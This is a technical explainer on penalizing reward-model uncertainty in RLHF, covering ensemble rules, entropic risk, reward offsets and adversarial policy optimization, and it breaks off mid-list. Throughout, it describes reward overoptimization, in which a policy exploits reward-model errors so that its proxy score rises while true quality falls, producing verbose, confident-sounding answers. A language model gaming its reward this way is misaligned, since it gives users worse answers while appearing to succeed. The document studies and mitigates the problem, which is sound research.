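# Penalizing reward model uncertainty during optimization: lower bounds, adversarial search and the choice of penalty weight

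## Why a learned reward needs a penalty, and the experiment used to test one

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to adjust a language model to people's preferences. Annotators compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model on the comparisons, then adjust the language model so that its responses score well on the reward model. Some of the scores are wrong because they are estimates from a limited set of comparisons. These errors don't average out, because the optimizer selects for high scores, and a response can score high either by being good or by being overrated. A penalty for uncertainty is an attempt to separate these cases by subtracting more from a score the more uncertain it is.

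### From comparisons to an optimized policy

The second model, the reward model, takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers usually build it from a pretrained language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with a small "head" that turns the network's internal representation of the text into a score (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

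Nobody observes the true score of a response, so the training has to work from comparisons alone. The usual link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that an annotator prefers response y₁ to response y₂ on prompt x is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A response with a reward one point higher than another's has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the preferences in the dataset as probable as possible under this formula. The formula uses only differences in reward, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the probabilities. This is harmless with one reward model, but Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that separately trained reward models can end up with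 different constants, which makes the lowest score among them meaningless. To fix this, they add a training term that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero.

The language model under training is the policy, written π. The standard objective is to maximize

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference model, normally the policy as it stood before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is an average over the policy's own responses: for each one, take the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The weight β sets the price of parting. The objective has a known optimum, in which each response's probability is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

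Most of the experiments use proximal policy optimization (PPO) to approach this optimum. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and PPO subtracts β times the log ratio for that response from the score. PPO then raises the probability of the words in responses that did better than expected and lowers it for words in the others. It clips the ratio between new and old probabilities at each update, which keeps each step small, but thousands of steps can still move the policy far from the reference model.

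Best-of-n sampling involves no training. The reference model writes n responses and the system returns the one with the highest reward. This too shifts the distribution of responses, and a short calculation gives the size of the shift. Rank all possible responses to a prompt by reward, and let u be the fraction that rank below a given one. For a single random response u is uniform between 0 and 1, and for the best of n it has density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under that density. Since log u averages −1/n there, the result is

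KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula gives a divergence of about 1.8 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) for 16 samples and about 8.4 for 12,500. It assumes a continuous ranking without ties. If a model has only a few distinct responses to a prompt, the true divergence levels off as the number of samples grows, while the formula's value keeps increasing. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) demonstrates this gap with numerical examples. The formula is therefore best read as an upper bound.

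### Why the search finds overrated responses

Suppose sixteen responses have exactly equal quality, and the reward model scores each with an independent error that has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest score will overrate its response by about 1.8 on average, because the response with the highest score is the one with the largest error. This bias grows slowly with the number of candidates n, roughly as √(2 log n) once n is large.

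When responses differ in quality, selecting for a high noisy score favors both better responses and luckier noise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, model the score as true quality X plus independent normal noise Z. On average, a share Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)) of a response's lead over the mean score is real. If quality and noise vary equally, that share is half. The share stays the same as the score rises, so in this model true quality keeps rising too, however hard one optimizes. Noise that is distributed the same way for every response therefore makes the reward model too optimistic about the selected responses, but it doesn't make optimization harmful.

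Something else must explain why true quality falls in experiments. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the reward model's failures outside its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may go on rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. The error is then large in some regions and small in others. Suppose nine responses in ten are of a familiar kind, with true quality spread around 0 with standard deviation 1, and the reward model scores them perfectly. The tenth is odd, with a true quality of −1 and a score of −1 plus an error with standard deviation 3. With ten candidates, the highest-scoring response is familiar about four times in five, and average true quality is close to 1. With a thousand candidates, about a hundred are odd, and the best score among them is about 6.5, compared with about 3.2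 among the familiar ones. The winner is now almost always odd, so average true quality falls to about −1 even though the winning score has risen.

Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy reward, the score being optimized, keeps rising while true quality declines. Practitioners see this in ordinary training runs. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes runs in which the training reward climbs steadily while downstream evaluations peak and then decline. Symptoms include verbose, confident-sounding answers.

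An uncertainty estimate is useful here because the errors are concentrated in odd responses. If the errors were equally large everywhere, subtracting a penalty based on their size would lower every score by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged. Here, subtracting twice the standard deviation of each response's error from its score brings the luckiest odd response down to about 0.5, and a familiar response wins again in nearly every draw of a thousand responses.

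The optimizer therefore needs two numbers per response, an estimated reward and a spread around it. An ordinary reward model supplies only the estimate. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares methods for obtaining the spread. It covers random dropout of network units, a Bayesian linear head, and reward ensembles, whose members may be small heads or light adapters on a shared network. The Bayesian head yields a confidence width √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where z is the response's feature vector in the last layer and H accumulates the feature differences of the training pairs. The width is therefore large in directions that few comparisons have tested. No method in the comparison was best across all datasets and model sizes.

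Whatever its source, the spread must measure uncertainty that comes from having too little data, which more comparisons would reduce, rather than disagreement among annotators about a response. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, add that the spread helps only if it tracks the reward model's actual errors. The example above assumed that it does. If the spread for the odd responses had been as small as for the familiar ones, the deduction would have had no effect.

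### What the KL penalty charges for

The KL penalty in the standard objective already discourages the policy from leaving the region where the reference model puts its probability, and overrated responses often lie outside that region. But the penalty depends only on distance from the reference model, not on how uncertain the reward estimate is. The optimum given earlier uses only the reference probability and the estimated reward. Suppose two responses are equally probable under the reference model and both score 2, but one score has a spread of 0.2 and the other a spread of 2. The optimal policy makes them equally probable at any β. The penalty also holds back responses that are known to be good. If the reference model writes a response a thousand times less often than an alternative, then at β = 1 that response needs a reward about 6.9 higher to become equally probable, even if many comparisons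 show that it is better.

Raising β therefore suppresses good and bad departures from the reference model together. Eisenstein and colleagues make the same objection, arguing that the policy should diverge where an improvement is certain and that the KL term does not directly address errors in the reward model. They add that the preference data usually come from a different model, in which case distance from the reference model does not measure distance from the reward model's training data.

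The amount of data is missing from the KL term as well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and ask how much reward an optimizer can gain from M comparisons within a KL budget of K. They prove that the gain over the reference model is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

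where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Two limits meet in this bound. A policy that stays near the reference model cannot select strongly. And M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, while every other response is, as far as the data show, merely average. The authors conclude that the budget should grow with log(pM), and that anything beyond this risks overoptimization. The independence assumption is severe, since a reward model exists to generalize from one response to similar ones, and p stands in for all of that. Even a well-chosen budget remains a single number for the whole policy. It settles how far to go and leaves open which directions are safe.

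### The ancestry in offline reinforcement learning

Researchers penalized uncertainty in offline reinforcement learning before they applied the idea to language models. In the offline setting, an agent learns from a fixed log of past actions and cannot try new ones. An action that the log covers poorly may look excellent by chance, and the agent cannot test it. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this spurious correlation and prove that subtracting a suitable measure of uncertainty removes its contribution to the loss. The remaining loss comes from poor coverage of the best policy, which no algorithm can avoid. Their penalty is the exploration bonus of online learning with its sign reversed, because an offline agent cannot experiment to resolve its uncertainty and should therefore avoid uncertain actions.

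Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, had already used a penalty of this kind. Their agent learns a model of its environment from logged data, trains inside that model, and receives the reward minus a multiple of the model's estimated error. If the error estimate is never too small, the penalized return is a lower bound on the true return, so a policy with a high penalized return has a true return at least as high. Earlier methods had kept the agent close to the logged behaviour, much as a KL penalty keeps a policy close to its reference model. Yu and colleagues wanted the agent to be able to depart from that behaviour where the learned model could be trusted. RLHF with a fixed preference dataset has the same structure, except that the reward is uncertain rather than the environment. The lower bound still requires an error estimate that is never too small, which is hard to obtain,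 and Yu and colleagues had to use a heuristic estimate in their implementation.

### The gold-reward experiment

Testing whether a penalty works requires knowing the true quality of many responses, and human judgements at that scale are too expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a large reward model in place of human annotators. This gold model labels pairs of responses, smaller proxy reward models train on the labels, and best-of-n or PPO optimizes the policy against a proxy. The gold model then scores the results. Plotting both rewards against KL divergence shows where the proxy reward departs from the gold reward, and by how much.

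In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) rebuilt this design with openly available models to test uncertainty penalties. Their policy is a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the Pythia family. The proxies, also made from Pythia models, have 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The gold model is a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences, taken from AlpacaFarm, a public toolkit for RLHF research.

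1. Fine-tune the policy and the proxies on 10,000 demonstrations of instruction-following.
2. Have the fine-tuned policy write two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, and label the one with the higher gold score as preferred.
3. In one version of the dataset leave the labels alone. In the other, reverse 25% of them, which is about the rate at which human annotators disagree.
4. Train five proxies on identical data with different random seeds. The seed changes the starting values of the scoring head and the order of the data, and nothing else.
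5. Optimize against the ensemble, with and without a penalty for disagreement, by best-of-n up to n = 12,500 and by 3,000 steps of PPO.

The baseline optimizes against one proxy at a time and averages the results over the five members. At the largest n, generating and scoring the responses to 1,000 prompts took about 700 GPU hours, which is why the curves stop there. Aouad and colleagues have since repeated the basic design, without uncertainty penalties, on much larger models.

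| | Gao and colleagues | Coste and colleagues | Aouad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold model | 6B | 7B | 70B |
| Proxy models | 3M to 3B | 7M, 44M, 1.3B | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B |
| Main policy | 1.2B | 1.4B | 4B |
| Comparisons | 100,000, a tenth held out | one pair for each of 46,000 prompts | up to 300,000 |
| Label noise | none | none or 25% | none or Bradley-Terry (33.6% of labels changed) |
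| Largest n in best-of-n | 60,000 | 12,500 | 8,192 |

Several features of the design affect how far its results generalize. The gold model is a neural network of the same general kind as the proxies, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the setup leaves out any gap between the labels and what people actually want. In all three versions, the training pairs come from the model that optimization starts from, so distance from the reference model is a reasonable measure of distance from the data. This probably makes the KL penalty look better than it would in practice. However, five proxies that share a pretrained network may share its mistakes, and their disagreement cannot reveal a mistake they all make. To study this problem, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five networks from scratch and fine-tuned each of them five times, which let them compare ensembles with and without shared pretraining.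 They used human preference data for two of their three tasks.

A practitioner with a reward model and an uncertainty estimate has four decisions to make, in order. The first is the form of the penalty, which may be a deduction from each response's own reward or an adversary that picks the worst plausible reward function for the policy as a whole. The second is where to apply it, which may be to the reward in PPO, for whole responses or single tokens, or to the ranking of candidates in best-of-n. The weight comes third, because the same number has a different effect when it multiplies a standard deviation than when it multiplies a variance. The fourth is how to test the penalty. The baseline should be a single reward model with a carefully tuned β, since almost any penalty will look good compared with unrestrained optimization.

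## Computing a cautious reward for each response

The simplest way to use a spread is to replace each response's estimated reward with a lower number and run the optimizer on that number instead. The replacement depends only on what the reward models predict for that one response. Several formulas for it are in use, and they can disagree about which response is best. Suppose the five members of a reward ensemble score three responses to the same prompt:

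| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Member 5 | Mean μ | Standard deviation σ | Variance σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| B | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 1.20 | 1.444 |
| C | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 0.24 | 0.056 |

Every member scores C above A, by margins of 0.1 to 1.0. Four members score B far above both, and member 5 scores it lowest. Each variance here is the sum of squared deviations divided by five, following Coste and colleagues. *RewardUQ* and Hahami and colleagues divide by four, which makes every variance 25% larger.

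### The rules and what they assume

The common rules turn these scores into the following cautious rewards.

| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, μ | 2.00 | 2.90 | 2.50 | B |
| μ − σ | 1.94 | 1.70 | 2.26 | C |
| μ − 3σ | 1.81 | −0.71 | 1.79 | A |
| μ − 0.5σ² | 2.00 | 2.18 | 2.47 | C |
| Minimum | 1.90 | 0.50 | 2.20 | C |
| Second-lowest score | 2.00 | 3.40 | 2.40 | B |
| μ/(1 + σ) | 1.88 | 1.32 | 2.02 | C |

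Coste and colleagues do not count the mean as a cautious rule, because a member that overrates a response still raises the average, by a fifth of its error in an ensemble of five. If, however, the five scores were draws from a correct posterior distribution, meaning one that combined the preference data with accurate prior beliefs, their average would be an unbiased estimate of the true reward. This would hold even for a response that an optimizer had selected, since a posterior mean already discounts scores that are high by chance. Reward models fitted to comparisons in the usual way do not give such a distribution. Any further deduction has to be justified by that failure, or by the view that a bad response does more harm than an equally good one does good.

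The rule μ − kσ is the lower confidence bound, and Eisenstein and colleagues use it with k = 1. If the reward is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the true value lies below the bound 16% of the time at k = 1 and about 2% of the time at k = 2. For an arbitrary distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that this rate is at most 1/(1 + k²), which is 50% at k = 1 and 20% at k = 2. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) instead starts from a chosen significance level and obtains the bound from the distribution that the reward estimate approaches as the dataset grows.

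In the example, μ − kσ selects B for k below about 0.41, C from there up to about 2.9, and A beyond that. The switch to A is a defect, because all five members score C above A, and so any weighted average of their scores would too. The switch happens because the members' scores differ on the size of C's lead, and a large k turns that difference into a deduction bigger than the lead itself. (If the variances are computed by dividing by four, the switch comes at about 2.6.) A general limit gives some warning of this defect. With m members, and σ as computed here, no score can lie more than √(m − 1) standard deviations below the mean, which is 2σ for five members. Any k above 2 therefore puts the cautious reward of every response on which the five members differ below its lowest score.

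Replacing the standard deviation with the variance gives μ − λσ², which Coste and colleagues call uncertainty-weighted optimization. The table uses λ = 0.5, the weight they found best for best-of-n. Squaring shrinks the deduction for mild disagreement and enlarges it for strong disagreement. For C, the deduction is 0.03, compared with 0.24 for a penalty of one standard deviation. The two deductions are equal when σ = k/λ, which is 2 points for k = 1 and λ = 0.5. All three responses have smaller spreads than that, so the variance penalty is milder for each of them. This rule still has the same defect, since it also ranks A above C when λ exceeds about 9.6.

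In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) compare the two deductions using a spread that does not come from disagreement between models. They train one reward model and approximate how far its adapter weights could move while still fitting the data, which gives a normal distribution for each score. When they combine several such models, they assume that the models' errors are independent, so the variance of the combined score is the average variance divided by the number of models. Five models with a variance of 1 each would have a combined variance of 0.2. An ensemble's disagreement does not shrink in this way as members are added. Independence is hard to defend for models trained on the same comparisons, and if their errors are positively correlated, the deduction will be too small.

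Using the minimum score, which Coste and colleagues call worst-case optimization, requires no penalty weight. They argue that one sound member is enough, because the lowest score does not overrate a response as long as at least one member does not overrate it. But a single member that underrates a response by 3 points lowers the minimum by up to 3 points, and in the example, member 5 could be the one that is wrong about B. The size of the ensemble also acts as a hidden weight. If scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below, so enlarging the ensemble makes the rule more severe.

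A low quantile depends less on any one member, but it is crude with only five members. The second-lowest score leaves out member 5's score for B entirely, so B wins. The rule makes more sense when a single network predicts the quantiles directly. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train such a network with the pinball loss, which weights errors in the two directions unequally. For the 10% quantile, each point by which the true rating exceeds the prediction adds 0.1 to the loss, and each point by which it falls short adds 0.9. The loss is therefore lowest when a tenth of the ratings fall below the prediction. Pan and colleagues use the median as the reward and the distance between quantiles as the uncertainty. Dorka (2024), as Hahami and colleagues report, optimizes the low quantiles themselves. Training this way requires numerical ratings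 rather than comparisons alone, and the spread between quantiles then also includes disagreement among annotators.

The last line of the table divides instead of subtracting. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, proposes μ/(1 + kσ), where σ is a weighted sum of two standard deviations, one across an ensemble and one across simulated annotators. She objects that subtracting a large penalty can push a score below zero, and that cutting scores off at zero leaves all sufficiently uncertain options tied. Division keeps a positive score positive and always lowers it as the uncertainty grows, but both properties require a positive μ. That condition is reasonable in her grid worlds and simulated robots, where a designer decides what a reward of zero means, but it is a poor fit for a reward model trained on comparisons, whose zero point is arbitrary.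 Subtracting 4 from every score in the example makes the rule select B, because division now moves B's negative mean up towards zero. Adding 10 instead makes it select A.

Pan and colleagues also multiply, but they first subtract the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score has no effect. They then give less weight to responses with wide intervals. This is not quite pessimism, because it also reduces the disadvantage of uncertain responses with below-average rewards.

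### An adversary who pays to lower the reward

Hahami and colleagues derive the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from a single formula. Let p be the distribution of plausible rewards for one response. For an ensemble of five, p puts a probability of one fifth on each member's score. An imaginary adversary may replace p with any other distribution Q over rewards, and wants the average reward to come out low. Moving away from p has a price, though, of β for each nat of KL divergence. The cautious reward r̃ is the lowest total of average reward and price that the adversary can reach:

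r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }.

Setting the derivative with respect to Q to zero gives the adversary's best choice, which tilts p towards low rewards:

Q\*(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/β) / Z, where Z = E_p[exp(−r/β)].

A short calculation confirms it. Taking logarithms, log Q\* = log p − r/β − log Z. Substituting this into the divergence between an arbitrary Q and Q\*, and multiplying by β, gives

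β · KL(Q ‖ Q\*) = β · KL(Q ‖ p) + E_Q[r] + β log Z.

The first two terms on the right are the quantity that the adversary minimizes. It therefore equals β · KL(Q ‖ Q\*) − β log Z. Only the divergence depends on Q, and it is never negative and reaches zero when Q = Q\*. What remains is

r̃ = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)],

which finance and statistics know as the entropic risk measure, apart from sign conventions. For B, where the members disagree most, the tilt is easy to see. Member 5 starts with a weight of 20%. At β = 10 the adversary raises it to 25%, and at β = 1 to 83%.

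When β is large, moving away from p costs so much that the adversary stays put, and r̃ is the mean. When β approaches zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score, and r̃ is the minimum. Between the two, expanding the logarithm gives

r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − κ₄/(24β³) + …,

where κ₃ is the third central moment, negative for a distribution with a long lower tail, and κ₄ measures how heavy the tails are compared with those of a normal distribution. For a normal distribution all terms after the second vanish, leaving μ − σ²/(2β). This is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β), so the derivation also offers a way to set the weight. The β here is the adversary's price. Hahami and colleagues set it equal to the weight of the KL penalty on the policy for simplicity, and acknowledge that the two need not coincide.

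Five scores that include an outlier are far from normally distributed. The next table compares the exact rule, applied directly to the members' scores, with its Gaussian form.

| β | A exact | B exact | C exact | A Gaussian | B Gaussian | C Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.82 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 2.83 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.93 | 2.47 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 2.47 |
| 0.1 | 1.98 | 0.66 | 2.34 | 1.98 | −4.32 | 2.22 |
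| 0.01 | 1.92 | 0.52 | 2.22 | 1.80 | −69.30 | −0.30 |

At β = 10 the exact rule and the Gaussian form both still choose B. At β = 1 both choose C, but the Gaussian form scores B too high because it ignores the long lower tail that member 5 creates. At small β the Gaussian form's scores are too low instead. With m members, the exact rule's score always lies between the lowest member's score and β log m above it. The Gaussian form has no lower bound, and it puts B below B's lowest member score once β is under about 0.30. At β = 0.01, a KL weight that Coste and colleagues use with PPO, it gives B a score of about −69, although no member scores B below 0.5. (Variances that divide by four give about −87.) The exact rule still chooses C at this β, while the Gaussian form chooses A, which every member ranks below C. This cannot happen under the exact rule, because raising any member's score always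 raises r̃.

Hahami and colleagues plot the same failure for an ensemble of ten in which two members flag a suspect response. They still recommend the Gaussian form as the default for small ensembles, because five or ten scores are too few to estimate the higher terms. This default is sensible as long as σ²/(2β) is no larger than the distance from the mean to the lowest score. Beyond that point, the Gaussian form falls below the lowest score, which is the better estimate, and a developer can use the lowest score instead. In the example at β = 0.01, this substitution gives the plain minimum for all three responses, and C again ranks first.

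Uncertainty about the reward does not by itself imply a deduction. Hahami and colleagues also derive a rule without an adversary, by treating exp(r/β) as the probability that a response is optimal and averaging it over the uncertain reward. The resulting reward, β log E_p[exp(r/β)], is never below the mean, so disagreement between members raises it. At β = 1, B gets a reward of 3.29. With the same β in the KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), and this factor differs between members. Using the mean reward is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the members' factors. This optimistic rule takes the arithmetic mean, which one very high factor can dominate, and the cautious rule takes the harmonic mean, which one very low factor can dominate. The reason to choose the cautious rule is to guard against errors in p itself.

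### Doubling the rewards

Rescaling the rewards can change the ranking under a variance penalty, because variance has the units of reward squared. Standard deviation has the same units as the reward, so if every member's scores double, μ, σ and μ − kσ all double, and the same k gives the same ranking. The variance quadruples, so λ must be halved to keep the ranking under μ − λσ². In the example, λ = 0.2 selects B, with 2.61 against 2.49 for C. If all the scores double and λ stays the same, the rule selects C, with 4.96 against 4.64 for B. The minimum and the quantiles need no adjustment. In the entropic rule, β has the units of reward and must double, which agrees with λ = 1/(2β). Singha's discount is also sensitive to scale, even though it uses a standard deviation, because it adds kσ to the unitless number 1.

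The scale of the rewards depends on how consistent the labels are, because the Bradley-Terry model ties each lead in reward to a fixed chance of preference. In one version of the dataset that Coste and colleagues built, a quarter of the labels are reversed at random. Even the clearest preference then appears in only 75% of the labels, so a well-fitted model gives the preferred response a lead of at most log 3, or about 1.1 points. On clean labels, the same pair might be several points apart. A λ that suits one dataset can therefore be far too large or too small for another, even when the underlying preferences are identical.

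### The constant that comparisons leave free

Adding a constant to all of a member's scores for a prompt doesn't change how well they fit the training comparisons, so each member's scores can have a different zero. Every rule so far treats the members' scores for a response as if they shared a common zero.

If we add 2 to each of member 5's scores, they become 4.0 for A, 2.5 for B and 4.4 for C. Member 5 still ranks C first and B last, by the same margins.

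| | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum, before | 1.90 | 0.50 | 2.20 | C |
| Minimum, after | 1.90 | 2.50 | 2.20 | B |
| σ, before | 0.06 | 1.20 | 0.24 | |
| σ, after | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.78 | |
| μ − σ, after | 1.60 | 2.90 | 2.12 | B |

The minimum now selects B, although no member's preferences have changed. The added constant also distorts the standard deviation and the variance. B is the one response on which the members truly disagree, but it now has the smallest spread of the three, so A and C are penalized more. Of these rules, only the mean keeps its ranking, because a constant added by one member raises the average of every response by the same amount.

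Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constants with their training term on each pair's summed reward. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the addition to the training loss is

η · (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))², with η small and positive.

They print it with a plus sign in an objective that they maximize, which would push the sums away from zero. In *RewardUQ* the term appears in a loss to be minimized, where the sign is correct. For a single pair, the term does not conflict with the preference data, because the data determine the difference between the two rewards and the term determines their sum. When a prompt has many pairs, the sums cannot all be zero at once, so the network has to compromise slightly. Since all ensemble members see the same pairs, their zero points nearly coincide, at the average quality of the training responses to that prompt. On new prompts, this agreement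 has to generalize, just as the rewards do. Reward models that learn from ratings of single responses, such as labels for toxicity or factual accuracy, already have a fixed zero and need no correction.

Another approach leaves training unchanged and removes the constant afterwards. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) does this for direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The reward for a response is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for that response and the reference model's. The method subtracts from each member's reward that member's average reward over logged responses to the same prompt that the member did not train on, then takes the minimum over members.

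The average needs to cover more than a handful of responses. If we subtract each member's own average over A, B and C from its scores in the example, the minimum correctly selects C, whatever constants the members add, but μ − σ puts B narrowly ahead, at −0.35 against −0.36. Member 5's low score for B lowers its average, which raises its adjusted scores for A and C above those of the other members, so the disagreement about B spreads to all three responses.

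Measuring uncertainty on reward differences avoids this. Within each ensemble member, this method subtracts the score of one reference response from the scores of the other responses to the same prompt, then computes the spread of the differences across members. With A as the reference, C's leads are 0.6, 0.1, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.4. Their mean is 0.50 and their standard deviation is 0.30, which gives a cautious lead of 0.20 at k = 1. B has a larger mean lead of 0.90, but its standard deviation of 1.21 gives a cautious lead of −0.31, so C ranks first. Adding 2 to all of member 5's scores changes none of these figures.

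*RewardUQ* also defines bounds on the difference between two responses, but it computes each response's interval before subtracting. The smallest plausible lead of C over A is then C's lower bound minus A's upper bound. This assumes that the member errors behind the two bounds occur together, and the result still contains the free constants. At k = 1, the change to member 5 lowers this lead from 0.20 to about −1.09, although every member still ranks C above A.

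Using differences requires choosing a reference response. The reference has no uncertainty, because its difference from itself is always zero, so other responses have to beat it convincingly. If B were the reference, its cautious lead would be 0, C's would be about −1.56, and B would win by default. The method therefore needs a reference whose quality is known to be acceptable, such as a response written by a person or by the model before optimization.

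### How much five members reveal

An ensemble's spread is an estimate. For a variance computed from m normally distributed scores, Hahami and colleagues give a relative error of √(2/(m − 1)), which is about 71% for five members. If the true variance is 1, a five-member estimate falls between roughly 0.12 and 2.8 in 95% of cases. The standard deviation has about half the relative error, near 35%. Reducing the variance's relative error to 20% would take 51 members.

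Errors of this size do more than add noise to the penalty, because the optimizer looks for responses with a high penalized reward and will find those whose spread was underestimated. With five members, the estimated variance is less than a tenth of the true variance about 2% of the time, so about twenty in a thousand highly uncertain responses will look almost certain. The penalty is meant to protect against selection for lucky errors, but the optimizer can also select for lucky errors in the penalty itself. The exact entropic rule is also affected. Its estimate from a finite number of members is too high on average across possible ensembles, because a few scores often miss the bad outcomes that would have lowered it. This bias grows with σ/β.

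Taking the minimum separately for each response can also give a policy a lower average reward than any single ensemble member does, and a larger ensemble would not remove this limitation. The minimum uses member 3's score for A, member 5's for B and member 2's for C, but no single member gives all three scores. For a policy that gives each response a third of the time, the three minima average 1.53, while the lowest average from a single member is 1.63, from member 5.

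## Optimizing against the worst plausible reward function

Suppose an adversary must choose one ensemble member and use its scores for everything the policy writes, instead of taking the lowest score for each response. In the five-member example, a policy that always gives response C then has a worst case of 2.20, from member 2. Giving B about 6% of the time raises the worst case to 2.28, because member 2 scores B well above C. Member 5 scores B at only 0.5 and C at 2.4, but a small share of B lowers the policy's average score under member 5 only slightly. A rule that scores each response separately would choose C every time, unless a KL penalty spread the probability across other responses.

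*Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, by Zhang, Ton and colleagues, extends this idea from a handful of reward functions to a continuous range. Its method, adversarial policy optimization (AdvPO), needs only one reward model. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024).

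### The set of plausible reward functions

The reward model turns a prompt x and a response y into an embedding e(x, y), a list of d numbers from the last layer of the network. The scoring head multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

r(x, y) = φᵀe(x, y).

AdvPO treats the embedding as reliable and the weights φ as uncertain. Zhang and colleagues argue that the embedding draws on pretraining with vast amounts of text, whereas the weights depend entirely on the preference data. Call the trained weights φ̂. How far the true weights might lie from φ̂ depends on which embeddings appeared in training, and a d × d matrix summarizes these:

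M = εI + Σ e(x, y) e(x, y)ᵀ.

The sum runs over every preferred and every rejected response in the data, and εI is a small multiple of the identity matrix that makes M invertible. M is large in directions where many training responses have large embeddings. The confidence region consists of all weights that satisfy

(φ − φ̂)ᵀ M (φ − φ̂) ≤ b².

This is an ellipsoid centered on φ̂, narrow in directions where M is large and wide where M is small. Within it, the reward of a single response can differ from its estimate by at most b·√(eᵀM⁻¹e). This bound can also serve as a per-response uncertainty.

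Zhang and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability, the true reward of a response lies within this distance of the estimate, plus a constant. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network and a condition on its neural tangent kernel, which describes how training on one example changes the predictions for others. The constant covers errors in the embedding. They drop it because it is the same for all responses and so cannot affect their ranking. However, the method cannot correct embedding errors, because the adversary can change only φ. If the network gives a good and a bad response the same embedding, no choice of φ can distinguish them. The theory also doesn't supply a usable value of b, so b must be tuned in practice.

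### Solving for the adversary's choice

AdvPO looks for the policy with the best worst case:

max over π, min over φ in the region, of E_π[φᵀe(x, y)] − E[φᵀe(x, y_ref)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here y_ref is a reference response to the same prompt. The KL term does not involve φ, so the adversary can ignore it. The rest depends on the policy only through one vector,

g = E_π[e(x, y)] − E[e(x, y_ref)],

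which is the average embedding of the policy's responses minus that of the reference responses. The adversary therefore has to minimize gᵀφ over an ellipsoid, and this problem has an exact solution.

1. Form the Lagrangian gᵀφ + (λ/2)[(φ − φ̂)ᵀM(φ − φ̂) − b²], in which the multiplier λ sets a price on leaving the region.
2. Set the derivative with respect to φ to zero. This gives g + λM(φ − φ̂) = 0, so φ = φ̂ − M⁻¹g/λ.
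3. The minimum of a linear function lies on the edge of the region. Substituting this φ into the constraint gives gᵀM⁻¹g/λ² = b², so λ\* = √(gᵀM⁻¹g)/b.
4. Put both results back into gᵀφ. The worst-case improvement over the reference responses is gᵀφ̂ − b·√(gᵀM⁻¹g).

The multiplier λ\* is determined by b and g rather than chosen, and it is unrelated to the weight λ in the variance penalty μ − λσ².

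In training, each response receives the reward it has under the adversary's weights:

r̂(x, y) − e(x, y)ᵀM⁻¹g/λ\*.

The deduction depends on the response through e and on the whole policy through g. Because g changes with the policy, the same response can lose reward at one point in training and gain it at another. PPO can still hold g fixed during an update. The adversary's weights already minimize the objective, so a small change in them has no first-order effect on the objective, and the gradient is the same as if g varied with the policy.

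Zhang and colleagues state the objective without pseudocode and do not specify how they estimate g. A direct implementation would average over the current batch:

1. After training the reward model, run all the preference data through it once, compute M and store M⁻¹.
2. At each PPO step, let the policy write responses to a batch of prompts, and record each response's embedding and estimated reward.
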